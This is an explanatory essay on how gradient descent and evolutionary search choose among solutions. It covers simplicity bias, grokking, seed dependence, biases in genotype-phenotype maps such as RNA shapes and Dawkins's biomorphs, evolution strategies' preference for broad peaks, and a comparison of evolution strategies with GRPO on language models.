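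Some obvious remedies fail. Shah and colleagues tried averaging several independently trained networks, but all of them relied on the simplest feature, so the average did too. Adversarial training, which adds inputs altered to cause mistakes to the training data, did not make the networks use the complex features either. *Gradient Starvation* proposes replacing the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. In theory, this stops one feature from suppressing the learning of another, and in the crescent experiment it restored the curved boundary.

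Changing the training data can also change which rule a model learns. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) trained transformers to turn statements into questions. A model could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules give the same question for "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", but only the second gives a correct question for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". All the training questions fit both rules. The models also had to copy some statements unchanged, and the researchers varied these statements. When none of them had a clause embedded in the middle, none of the 50 runs learned the correct rule. When all of them had such a clause, most runs learned it.

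### The first fitting solution may not be the last

Grokking is delayed generalisation. A network fits its training cases early, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then starts to get them right. Researchers first noticed it in networks learning modular addition.

The linear model with the training case (1, 2) and right output 5 shows how this can happen. Starting at (3, 0), gradient descent first fits the case at (3.4, 0.8). Weight decay adds a small penalty on large weights, here 0.001 times the sum of their squares. With this penalty and the same step size of 0.05 as before, the model fits almost perfectly within ten steps. The penalty then slowly moves the weights along the line of fitting solutions towards (1, 2), closing one ten-thousandth of the remaining distance at each step. The output for the new input (1, 0) falls from 3.4 to 1.02 over about 46,000 steps, while the training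 error hardly changes. If the right answer is 1 and anything below 1.5 counts as correct, the model's answer switches suddenly from wrong to right after about 15,700 steps.

Longer training does not help if nothing moves the model away from its first solution. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* varied the size of the starting weights in an image network. With SGD at a low learning rate, every version fitted over 99.5% of the training images, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left this gap almost unchanged. A tenfold higher learning rate combined with weight decay cut it to 0.3 percentage points. The paper measures the total effect of weight decay as its strength times the sum of all the learning rates. This product also determines how far the weights move in the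 linear example.

This can also happen without weight decay. Adam reduced the gap to 4.3 points without it, and with large batches the network's accuracy on new images kept improving after it had fitted the training images. A well-tuned version of SGD, with weight decay and altered copies of the images, removed the gap.

Language tasks show a similar transition. Qin and colleagues cite work in which transformers first learned the rule based on word order, then switched to the grammatical rule if trained for long enough. Delayed generalisation does not necessarily lead to a different kind of solution, though. *Same features, different encodings* compared grokking with steady learning on three tasks, including modular addition and handwritten digits, and found that both led to the same features, encoded differently.

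### Path dependence

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. When path dependence is high, what a network learns early persists, and small changes in training can lead to different final behaviour. When it is low, different runs produce similar behaviour, and later learning often replaces earlier learning. Gradient starvation is a reason to expect high path dependence, while grokking is a reason to expect low path dependence. Researchers can test for path dependence by repeating a training run with a different random seed, which sets the starting weights, the order of the data or both.

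Early training is extremely sensitive to changes in individual weights. Kwok and colleagues copied an image network, changed the copy slightly, and trained both networks on the same batches in the same order. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to send the networks to different minima, with a region of higher loss on the straight line between them. The same change had much less effect after 0.5% of training. Reordering the hidden units to match the two networks did not remove the region of higher loss, so they were probably not the same function with its units in a different order. Pretrained networks were far more stable, although further pretraining made some language models less stable during fine-tuning.

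Models with different weights can have similar abilities. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 language-model training runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. For a given size, accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two runs whose loss had spiked during training. Agreement on individual answers was only moderate. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), it peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) also found very similar large-scale structure in four seeds of one model, with differences in the details.

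Fehlauer and colleagues measured how far the predicted probabilities differed between seeds of the same models. The predictions became more alike while the models were learning word frequencies, diverged sharply when the models began to use context, and then slowly converged again. Larger models converged faster in the last phase, while seeds of the smallest models ended up about as different from one another as they had been at the start. Predictions were most similar for common words and for grammatical words such as "the". For rare words, they differed more after training than before it. All the models improved throughout training, so they were improving in different ways.

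Models with similar training losses can also score very differently on specific tests. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports results from eight random seeds of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The model's ability to predict text was relatively stable across seeds, but many benchmark scores varied greatly, even when only the starting weights differed.

The variation can be greatest where the training data fit more than one rule. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, every run answered questions like those in training perfectly. On questions that distinguished the two rules, every run that settled on one rule scored either 0% or 100%, and with some mixtures of data the score depended on the seed. Other runs kept switching between the rules. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) trained transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits, alongside related tasks with up to 32 digits. Their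 ability to add the longer numbers varied considerably across five sets of starting weights, although the data were identical.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. Larger models were more likely to succeed, so a skill that seems to appear suddenly at a certain size may just have become gradually more likely as models grew.

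The researchers found a similar split in a pretrained language model with 0.5 billion parameters. They replaced its final layers with random weights and retrained it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions, repeating this 80 times. When 10% of the data were questions, some runs failed to answer in the right format and scored close to zero, while others scored at least as well as guessing. A model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded consistently with the same mixture. A larger model or more relevant data can therefore remove the dependence on the seed.

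Agreement between seeds does not rule out path dependence, because a deliberate change in training can lead to places that random starts almost never reach. One such change is the order of the data. Suppose that a parameter $w$ starts at 0, source A has the loss $(w-1)^2$, source B has the loss $2(w+1)^2$, and the learning rate is 0.1. One step on A and then one on B gives −0.28, while the opposite order gives −0.12, because the first step changes the slope for the second. For small steps, the difference between the two orders is approximately

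$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2\,(H_B\,g_A - H_A\,g_B)$$

where $g$ is the slope and $H$ the curvature of each source's loss at the start. Making the steps ten times smaller makes the difference a hundred times smaller.

Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, used this formula to work out which of two sources a language model had trained on first. Given one model trained in each order, the method correctly matched each model to its order in 92% of cases across four language models, compared with 50% for guessing. The trace of the training order fades with further training. With AdamW, whose running averages also depend on the order, the difference between the two models shrinks only in proportion to the step size.

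A planned order, or curriculum, can have larger effects. *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?* (2026) found that a curriculum changed which word orders language models predicted best, generally by more than the variation between seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested training on synthetic data before ordinary text. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the effect on each category of practical task went in the same direction across all three seeds. The effect on grammar ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, less than the 1.6-point spread between seeds without the synthetic data.

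## Which solutions does evolutionary search prefer?

In evolutionary search, selection can act only on variants that mutation has already produced, whereas gradient descent calculates which change would help. The genotype is the inherited information, and the phenotype is the form or behaviour that develops from it. The genotype-phenotype map corresponds to a network's parameter-function map, in that many genotypes usually produce the same phenotype, just as many parameter settings usually produce the same function. If some phenotypes have far more genotypes than others, mutation will produce them far more often, whatever their fitness.

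### How long a variant takes to appear

Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, calculated how long a population takes to discover a new phenotype. Suppose that $N$ individuals share one phenotype, that each genotype has $L$ letters, and that each letter mutates with a small probability $\mu$ per generation. The population then produces about $NL\mu$ mutants per generation. If a share $\phi$ of these mutants have the new phenotype, the chance that it has not appeared after $t$ generations is about $e^{-NL\mu\phi t}$. Setting this to one half gives the median discovery time:

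$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{NL\mu\,\phi}$$

If mutations led to all genotypes equally often, $\phi$ would equal $F$, the share of all genotypes that produce the phenotype. Real mutations reach only nearby genotypes, but Schaper and Louis found that $\phi$ is still roughly proportional to $F$ for the phenotypes within reach. The time to discover a phenotype therefore scales as $1/F$.

With 100 mutants per generation, a phenotype with an $F$ of $10^{-4}$ appears about once every 100 generations, and one with an $F$ of $10^{-8}$ about once every million. Suppose the common phenotype raises fitness by 1%. Most new mutants die out by chance, and one with this advantage spreads only about 2% of the time, so a successful one takes about 5,000 generations to appear. The rare phenotype has only a 0.5% chance of appearing even once in that time, and selection can't favour it before it appears, even if it is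 far fitter. Schaper and Louis call this the arrival of the frequent.

The formula assumes that the population has spread over many genotypes. When mutations are very rare, nearly all individuals have the same genotype, and a larger population mostly repeats the same mutations. The population then has to drift to other genotypes before it can produce anything new. Beyond a certain size, a larger population therefore doesn't shorten the discovery time, which is still proportional to $1/\phi$.

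Schaper and Louis tested the theory on RNA, a chain of four kinds of letter that folds into a shape a computer can predict. Chains of 20 letters have about 1.1 trillion possible sequences but only 11,219 shapes. Starting from one common shape, the simulated populations found the most frequent alternatives in about 1,000 generations. After two billion generations, they had still missed over 42% of the shapes that a single mutation could have produced. Frequency did not fully predict which shapes the populations found, because almost a quarter of the other shapes, including some common ones, were more than one mutation away from the starting shape.

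In another simulation, a population of 1,000 could evolve either of two fitter shapes. Mutation produced one about 45 times as often as the other, and this frequent shape was much more likely to take over, even when the rare one was much fitter. No single mutation led from one shape to the other, so a population that had adopted the frequent shape was stuck on a local peak.

### Symmetry and simplicity in molecules

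The simplicity bound predicts that phenotypes produced by a large share of genotypes will be simple. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) looked for this pattern in 34,287 protein complexes, groups of protein units that bind together. It measured complexity by the number of different binding surfaces needed to assemble each complex. Among complexes of six units, the most common needed few kinds of surface and were highly symmetrical.

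The researchers simulated a case in which symmetry had no effect on fitness, to test whether it could be common for reasons other than usefulness. Each genome contained rules for sticking square tiles together, and fitness depended only on the size of the finished shape, with a maximum at 16 tiles. More than 13 million shapes have 16 tiles, and all were equally fit. Only 17 of them look the same after a quarter turn, but these made up about 30% of the shapes that took over in the simulations. How often a shape evolved closely matched how often random genomes produced it. Repetitive shapes need few rules, which leaves the rest of the genome free to vary, like the free bits in the ten-bit string.

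Natural RNA shows a similar pattern. For 30-letter chains, Johnston and colleagues compared how often 17,603 shapes occur in a database of natural RNA with how often random sequences produce them. The correlation was 0.71. For 100-letter chains, grouped into broad types of shape, it was 0.92. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (Martin, Camargo and Louis, 2024) cites a result for 126-letter chains. About a trillion types are possible, but all 68 types in a database of natural RNA were among the 96 that random sequences produce most often.

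Johnston and colleagues also studied a model of the yeast cell cycle, in which 60 equations with 156 parameters describe how molecules regulate cell division. They drew five million random settings of the parameters and recorded how the amount of one important molecule rose and fell. Simple curves were much more common than complex ones, and the curve of natural yeast was both the simplest and the most common. This is weaker evidence than the RNA results because every parameter was kept between a quarter and twice its natural value, so the sample covered only the region around natural yeast.

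### Dawkins's biomorphs

Richard Dawkins introduced biomorphs in *The Blind Watchmaker* to show how much selection can achieve. A biomorph is a branching line drawing built from nine genes. Eight determine the lines, and the ninth sets the number of rounds of branching. Dawkins bred biomorphs by choosing which offspring to keep, gradually steering them towards shapes he liked.

Martin and colleagues used the same model to study the supply of variants. They drew all 46,118,408 genotypes within a fixed range and reduced each drawing to a 30-by-30-pixel grid, which left about 9.8 million different shapes. About nine million shapes came from two genotypes each, but the number of genotypes per shape ranged over six orders of magnitude. The shapes that came from the most genotypes were all simple, though some simple shapes came from few.

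Unused genes cause much of this imbalance. If branching stops after three rounds, three of the line genes have no effect, and each can take any of seven values. That allows 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 combinations, and mirror-image settings double the number to 686 genotypes for each shape. After four rounds, only one gene is unused, so a shape has 14 genotypes. With more rounds, every gene matters and a shape has only two. These figures exclude other settings that draw the same picture. These duplicates also favour simple shapes, and Martin and colleagues still found a bias towards simplicity when they fixed the number of rounds at eight.

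They then tested whether this bias could outweigh selection. A population of 500 began with one shape and could evolve into either of two fitter ones. Mutation produced the less fit of these two (the frequent shape) about 50 times as often as the fitter one (the rare shape). The population had about 0.45 mutants per generation, so by Schaper and Louis's reasoning the frequent shape should appear about every 230 generations and the rare one about every 12,000. They ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of fitness advantages. Whatever its advantage, the rare shape seldom appeared before the frequent one had taken over.

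Selection was still necessary for either shape to spread reliably, and the rare shape did best when its advantage over the frequent one was largest. The result also depends on where the population starts. A shape with only two genotypes has at most 36 possible mutations, so mutation can't produce any one new shape vastly more often than another. Martin and colleagues estimate that most of the biomorphs in Dawkins's book are complex shapes with few genotypes, and there is little bias among equally rare shapes.

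### The case for selection

The older explanation for symmetrical proteins is that symmetry is useful. According to *Extent of Structural Asymmetry in Homodimeric Proteins*, the units of a symmetrical complex can work together and bind several targets at once, and symmetry prevents proteins from joining into endless arrays that can cause disease. *Exploring protein symmetry at the RCSB Protein Data Bank* describes a successful prediction based on function. In 1956, before anyone had determined the detailed structure of a biological molecule, Francis Crick and James Watson predicted that the hollow shells of spherical viruses would have cubic symmetry. But their reasoning also relied on economy, since a small virus has too little genetic material to encode a large shell without repeating a small protein.

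Physics may favour symmetry too. *Rationally Designed Protein Building Blocks for Programmable Hierarchical Architectures* attributes the symmetry of protein complexes to selection for good contacts between units and compares this with clusters of atoms, where symmetrical packing has the lowest energy. *Extent of Structural Asymmetry in Homodimeric Proteins* cites evidence that even random surfaces tend to be attracted to copies of themselves. Symmetrical complexes would then arise more often for a reason the tile simulation leaves out.

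The tile simulation shows that symmetry can become common without any advantage, but not that it had no advantage in the history of real proteins. Johnston and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the supply of variants is the main explanation. They argue this partly because frequency and complexity are related in very similar ways in protein complexes and tile shapes, although they accept that the match is probably so close partly by chance. The protein data are also an imperfect sample of nature. *Functional determinants of protein assembly into homomeric complexes* notes that the high share of complexes made from identical units partly reflects biases in how researchers determine structures.

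In *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf* (2022), Johnston, Dingle and colleagues agree that asymmetry is often useful, perhaps including in brains. They propose two tests of their theory, which predicts that early forms should be simpler than later ones and that random mutations should tend to simplify forms. Martin and colleagues cite experiments on mouse teeth that support the second prediction. Mutations that simplify a tooth are more common because making it more complex requires coordinated changes in several developmental pathways.

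In *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly*, Agrawal, Bohlin and Louis (2026) extended the tile model to cubes. The chance that random rules would build a structure fell roughly exponentially as the information needed to specify it increased. Symmetry alone did not determine this chance. A row of four cubes and a square of four cubes have the same overall symmetry, but the row needs more information because its end cubes have to differ from its middle cubes, while all four cubes in the square can be identical. Agrawal and colleagues say it is an open question whether nature's economical designs are common because they are useful or because they are easy to find.

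Ard Louis co-wrote nearly all the studies that support the second explanation, as well as the related work on neural networks by Valle Pérez, Mingard and their colleagues, so more tests by other groups would be valuable. The theory may also not apply to traits such as height, which many genes each affect slightly. Johnston and colleagues suggest that mutation may supply variation in these traits more evenly, and that populations already contain plenty of such variation.

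A bias towards simple variants can also speed up adaptation if the environment rewards regular forms. Hernández-Orozco, Kiani and Zenil (2017), in *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution*, simulated evolution towards target patterns of zeros and ones. Regular targets took fewer mutations to reach when mutations were biased towards simple results than when all mutations were equally likely. The researchers expected a smaller advantage for less regular targets.

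### Neutral networks

Here, a mutation is neutral if it leaves the phenotype unchanged. A neutral network is a set of genotypes that share a phenotype and are connected by neutral mutations. For example, 128 settings of the ten-bit string produce the behaviour that needs three particular bits. Flipping any of the seven free bits doesn't change the behaviour, so a population could move through all 128 settings one mutation at a time.

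A phenotype's robustness is the average share of mutations that are neutral. It is 70% for the behaviour that needs three bits and 20% for the one that needs eight. The first behaviour is 32 times as common but only 3.5 times as robust, because each free bit doubles the number of settings but adds only one neutral mutation. Robustness therefore rises with the logarithm of frequency. Martin and colleagues found roughly this relationship in biomorphs and cite evidence for it in RNA and several protein models. If each behaviour's settings were scattered at random, robustness would be only about 12.5% and 0.4%.

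Most mutations of a robust genotype leave its phenotype unchanged. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) explains that whether robustness prevents adaptation depends on how one measures evolvability, or the potential to produce new phenotypes. Evolvability can be measured for a genotype, as the number of different phenotypes its mutations can produce, or for a phenotype, as the number that mutations of any genotype with that phenotype can produce.

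In biomorphs, more robust genotypes could mutate into fewer new shapes, but more robust shapes could mutate into more. As a population drifts, changes can build up in unused genes without affecting the biomorphs' shapes. A mutation that adds another round of branching brings some of these genes into use, so it produces different shapes in different individuals.

Drift can also make distant phenotypes easier to reach. Dawkins once bred an insect-like biomorph, failed to record its genotype, and took a long time to find it again. Martin and colleagues found that the shortest path from a single dot to a beetle-shaped biomorph takes 13 mutations. With 18 possible mutations at each step, the chance of following one such path at random is about $5 \times 10^{-17}$. Selection can guide a population along the path only if the intermediate shapes keep getting fitter. Drift can carry a population through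 neutral mutations, and a path with more of these can pass through fewer shapes, so fewer have to be improvements.

### Survival of the flattest

High mutation rates give robust phenotypes a further advantage. Suppose that individuals of type A have 1.2 offspring on average and individuals of type B have 1, but every mutation kills a type A while only half of all mutations kill a type B. If each offspring has $U$ mutations on average, the expected numbers of surviving offspring per parent are

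$$1.2\,e^{-U} \quad\text{and}\quad e^{-U/2}$$

When $U$ is 0.1, these are about 1.09 for A and 0.95 for B, so A wins. When $U$ is 1, they are about 0.44 and 0.61, so B wins. The two are equal when $U$ is about 0.36. In 2001, Claus Wilke and colleagues described this effect in digital organisms, which are self-copying computer programs. They called it the survival of the flattest, because a robust type is on a flat part of the fitness landscape, where small genetic changes do little harm.

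In Schaper and Louis's simulation with two fitter RNA shapes, the rare shape was also less robust. At high mutation rates, the population was more likely to find the rare shape, but that shape then produced more harmful mutants and so was less able to take over. The arrival of the frequent depends instead on the population not finding the rare shape in time, and doesn't require a difference in robustness.

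Flatness has a clearer role in evolutionary search than in neural networks, where rescaling the weights can change flatness without affecting how well the network generalises. When mutations are frequent, two genotypes with the same phenotype can leave different numbers of healthy offspring because one is more robust to mutation.

### Changing goals and adaptability

Some mutations change the effects of later mutations. Suppose a plant's environment switches between dry and wet every 1,000 generations. Dry periods favour thick leaves and deep roots, while wet periods favour thin leaves and shallow roots. In one lineage, different genes control the two traits, and adapting takes 300 generations after each switch. In another, a single gene controls both, and adapting takes 50. If poorly adapted plants have 10% lower fitness, the second lineage has an average fitness advantage of 10% × 250/1,000,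 or 2.5%.

Changing goals can also favour modular designs, in which one part can change without disrupting the others. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon simulated the evolution of small logic circuits with four inputs, grouped into two pairs. One goal was to detect when the inputs differed within both pairs, and the other was to detect when they differed within at least one. When the goal stayed the same, the circuits that evolved were usually not modular. When the two goals alternated, the circuits evolved a separate module for each pair, and could switch goals by changing how they combined the modules' outputs. Alternating the goals favoured keeping these modules because both goals used them, so it would not have this effect if the goals had nothing in common.

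In 2026, people comparing evolution with machine learning debated how strongly selection favours adaptability itself. One side argued that, over long periods, selection shapes genomes so that common mutations produce the kinds of change that organisms repeatedly need. Critics replied that genetic changes which improve adaptability usually spread because they are useful in themselves, with adaptability as a by-product. Sexual reproduction strengthens this objection because it mixes genes in each generation, so a gene that helps produce useful mutations is often separated from them and does not spread with them. Critics accepted that selection for adaptability could be stronger in asexual organisms.

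The other side conceded that selection rarely favours adaptability at the expense of present fitness. It pointed to changes that barely reduce present fitness, such as spare copies of a gene, which can later evolve new functions. The two sides still disagree mainly about how often such changes persist because of their later benefits. Martin and colleagues think that selection probably acts on some changes to the genotype-phenotype map, and propose studying this by letting the rules of biomorph development evolve.

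### A genome specifies a learner

The human genome has about three billion letters, which can hold at most about six billion bits, while the brain has about 100 trillion connections. Genes therefore cannot specify every connection, let alone the right behaviour for every situation. Instead, they guide the growth of an animal that then learns. Selection can favour a behaviour only through genes that tend to lead to it as the animal develops. The same genes may lead to different behaviour in an animal that grows up in different surroundings.

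Grimmer's *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* models the genome as setting a learner's starting state and its learning rule. In the main example, young birds must recognise a series of predators, and each failure kills the bird with probability $\epsilon$. A bird that fails $k$ times survives with probability $(1-\epsilon)^k$. If $\epsilon$ is 1%, a slow learner that fails 100 times has a 37% chance of surviving, while a fast learner that fails 20 times has an 82% chance. Selection therefore favours the fast learner even if both birds would eventually become equally skilled.

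A genome could reduce these failures by encoding knowledge of predators or by improving how the bird learns. Knowledge of a particular predator is useful only if later generations still meet it, so a changing environment favours better learning. Grimmer's model allows both kinds of adaptation, and the fitness landscape determines which one evolves. The argument is mathematical, and it assumes asexual organisms whose genes vary continuously.

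Biologists call the influence of learning on evolution the Baldwin effect. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan demonstrated it in a well-known 1987 simulation. Each organism had 20 connections that could each be on or off, and only one of the roughly one million combinations was useful. Genes fixed some connections and left the rest for the organism to set by trial and error. Without learning, an organism with 19 correct connections would be no fitter than one with none, so selection could not guide the search. With learning, organisms that inherited more correct connections found the useful combination sooner and had more offspring. They did not pass on what they had learned, but over generations their genes came to fix many of the connections that earlier organisms had needed to learn.

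More recent simulations have combined evolution with gradient descent. Researchers trained each neural network briefly and selected those that performed best afterwards, but the offspring inherited their parents' weights from before training. One task was to learn the attributes of animals and plants. After 4,000 generations, the evolved networks did no better before training than networks that had not evolved, but they mastered the task in about 150 rounds of training, compared with about 1,600 without evolution.

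Because the task was the same in every generation, the networks may have inherited knowledge of it that did not show in their performance, rather than becoming better learners in general. A second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, somewhat supports this explanation. The evolved networks dropped the pole as quickly as untrained ones, but their choices between left and right agreed with those of successfully trained networks more often than chance.

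## When do evolutionary search and gradient descent find different solutions?

An evolution strategy can closely match gradient descent or behave quite differently, depending largely on the size of the random changes it makes to copies of the model. If the changes are very small, the copies' scores reflect only the local slope. If they are larger, the scores also reflect how quickly performance drops in all directions, which the slope at a single point does not show.

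### The slope of an average

Let $R(\theta)$ be the reward of a model with parameters $\theta$, where higher is better. An evolution strategy scores copies with parameters $\theta + \sigma\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is a list of independent random numbers, each from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. The average reward of the copies is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\right]$$

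Moving $\theta$ slightly does not change the reward at any given point, only how often copies land there. For a copy at $z = \theta + \sigma\varepsilon$, the logarithm of the probability density changes at a rate of $(z-\theta)/\sigma^2$, which equals $\varepsilon/\sigma$. Weighting each reward by this rate gives the slope of the average:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon\, R(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\right]$$

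An evolution strategy estimates this from a limited number of copies. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that the method works even where $R$ jumps and has no slope, because averaging over the noise smooths out the jumps.

Expanding $R$ around $\theta$ shows how the average differs from the reward itself. The terms in $\varepsilon$ average to zero, as do the products of different entries, while the square of each entry averages to one. For small $\sigma$, this leaves

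$$J(\theta) \approx R(\theta) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H(\theta)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of $R$. Its trace, tr $H$, is the sum of the curvatures along the individual parameters. These are negative at a peak, so the extra term penalises sharp peaks. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the penalty vanishes and the search follows the ordinary gradient.

For example, take a bell-shaped peak with height $h$ and width $w$ in a model with one parameter. Copies centred on the peak have an average reward of $hw/\sqrt{w^2+\sigma^2}$. When $\sigma$ is 0.5, a peak of height 1 and width 0.1 averages 0.20, while one of height 0.8 and width 1 averages 0.72. When $\sigma$ is 0.05, the averages are 0.89 and 0.80, so the narrow peak has the higher average. The two averages are equal when $\sigma$ is about 0.076.

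On a landscape that is the sum of these two peaks, with their centres 2 apart, an evolution strategy with $\sigma = 0.5$ leaves the narrow peak even if it starts at the top. Gradient ascent, which is gradient descent with the sign reversed, stays there. The evolution strategy favours broad peaks because of the objective it maximises, whereas it is disputed whether SGD favours flat settings. With either method, a flat setting does not necessarily generalise better.

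### Walking robots

In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested the preference for broad peaks on simple landscapes with two parameters. One was shaped like a doughnut, with zero reward in the hole. When the noise $\sigma$ was 0.16, the evolution strategy settled over the hole, because many of its copies landed on the ring around it. When $\sigma$ was 0.002, it stopped at the edge, as did a search that followed the local slope. On another landscape, a ridge that rose as it narrowed, the evolution strategy with large noise could not get far along the ridge and missed the best solutions.

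They then trained networks with about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk, using an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm and TRPO (a gradient-based method). They compared ten networks from each method at similar levels of performance. They randomly disturbed each network's weights 1,000 times, with the same amount of noise as the evolution strategy had used in training. The evolution strategy's networks kept significantly more of their performance than the others, followed by TRPO's and then the genetic algorithm's.

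The genetic algorithm also mutates and selects, so its poor result suggests that the robustness came from maximising an average over fixed noise, not from evolutionary search in general. It selected individuals by their own scores and needed mutations about nine times smaller to train successfully. Selection can still favour robustness in natural populations when mutation rates are high, an effect known as "survival of the flattest".

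Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences*, argued that landscapes with two parameters exaggerate the contrast. A finite-difference method estimates the slope by comparing the rewards at two nearby points. When the number of parameters $d$ is large, almost all random perturbations have a length close to $\sigma\sqrt d$, so an evolution strategy is nearly equivalent to a finite-difference method that takes steps of that length. Both methods approximate the true slope only if the steps are small enough. With a billion parameters and a $\sigma$ of 0.001, the steps are about 32 units long.

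Sarkar and colleagues proved a related result for a broad class of rewards. As models grow, the update approaches the ordinary gradient if $\sigma$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt d$, so that the total length of a perturbation shrinks towards zero. Neither result contradicts the walking experiment, because TRPO does not estimate the slope from large random changes to the weights.

### When selection takes a gradient step

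Ordinary selection can also follow the slope. Suppose that half of a population has a parameter value of 0.9 and half has 1.1, and that fitness equals this value. If the number of offspring is proportional to fitness, 55% of the next generation inherit the higher value, and the mean rises from 1 to 1.01. In general, the change in the mean is approximately

$$\Delta\bar\theta \approx \frac{\text{variance} \times \text{slope of fitness}}{\text{mean fitness}}$$

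This is a gradient step, with the variance acting as part of the learning rate. It matches ordinary gradient ascent under four conditions:

- Fitness is close to a straight line across the range of values in the population.
- All parameters vary independently and by the same amount. If one varies twice as much as another, the same slope moves it four times as far.
- The population is large enough for chance differences to average out.
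- The number of offspring is proportional to fitness, and the population stays in one cluster that its mean describes well.

A search that keeps the better of one parent and one offspring comes close to meeting these conditions. If its mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction, its average step points straight up the slope, but the step's length does not depend on the slope's steepness. Living things usually violate the condition that mutations be equally likely in every direction, because mutation produces some forms far more often than others.

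Large mutations violate the first condition and can find solutions that the local slope does not lead to. One of Lehman and colleagues' landscapes had a gap of zero reward with better solutions beyond it. An evolution strategy with a $\sigma$ of 0.18 crossed the gap because some of its copies landed on the far side. In a second version with nothing beyond the edge, the strategy stayed where it was. Slope-following with momentum, which keeps the search moving in its recent direction, also crossed the gap, but it went over the edge in the second version.

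A population can also occupy several fitness peaks at once. Its mean may then lie in a valley that contains no individuals, so the gradient at the mean is a poor predictor of how selection will change the population. A lineage on a lower peak can survive for a while and later find a path to a higher one. Gradient descent has only one current parameter setting, so it cannot maintain a second solution alongside the first.

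Recombination, which builds offspring from parts of two parents, has no counterpart in a gradient step. If two parameters contribute separately and each parent has a different one right, a quarter of their offspring will inherit both good values. But recombination can break solutions whose parts depend on each other. In the earlier model with output $a \times b \times$ input, the settings (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) both make the output equal the input. An offspring that takes $a$ from the first parent and $b$ from the second multiplies its input by 100. Recombination therefore favours parts that work in many combinations, while gradient descent can find parts that work only with each other.

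### Thirty copies and billions of parameters

In language models, the third condition fails badly. Dailey and colleagues divided each step of an evolution strategy into a part that points up the slope and a part at right angles to it. If the reward is locally a straight slope, the uphill part has an expected length of $\alpha$, the step size, and the sideways part has a typical length of

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{N}}$$

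where $N$ is the number of copies. With seven billion parameters and 30 copies, the sideways part is about 15,000 times as long as the uphill part.

Averaging over the copies still helps because it keeps the uphill part the same but makes the sideways part about 5.5 times shorter than it would be with one copy. Dailey and colleagues compared averaging with following only the best of 30 copies, scaled down to a normal step size. Following the best copy improved the model on small Sudoku puzzles, but averaging improved it more. Reducing $\sigma$ to a tenth or a quarter of its usual value produced more copies that beat their parent, but training made much less progress because the differences between copies were too small to distinguish from noise.

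In the linear model, gradient descent settles at the fitting solution nearest to its start, but the sideways movement keeps an evolution strategy from settling there. With a single training case of input (1, 2) and output 5, gradient descent never changes the model's output for the input (2, −1). An evolution strategy does change it, as its weights drift along the line of fitting solutions. Nothing pulls the weights back, because adding noise to them raises the average squared error by the same amount everywhere on the line.

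### Evolution strategies against GRPO

Companies usually fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own outputs. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, samples several answers to each question and uses gradients to make those that score above the group's average more likely. GRPO explores by varying the answers, whereas an evolution strategy varies the model's weights.

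Qiu and colleagues compared the two methods on Countdown, a puzzle in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. The evolution strategy was more accurate on all seven models they tested. It used the same settings throughout, while they tuned GRPO separately for each model. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same evolution strategy but a different implementation of GRPO, and did not find this advantage. The table gives the Countdown accuracy of the two models that both groups tested, with the better of Qiu and colleagues' two GRPO results:

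| Model | Study | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

GRPO's score with the Qwen model was almost four times as high in the second study as in the first, so the setup mattered more than the choice of method. Abdi and colleagues suggest that the studies may disagree because they implemented, tuned or evaluated GRPO differently. They also tested both models on three sets of mathematics problems. Apart from Llama on Countdown, the two methods scored within about four percentage points of each other, with GRPO usually ahead.

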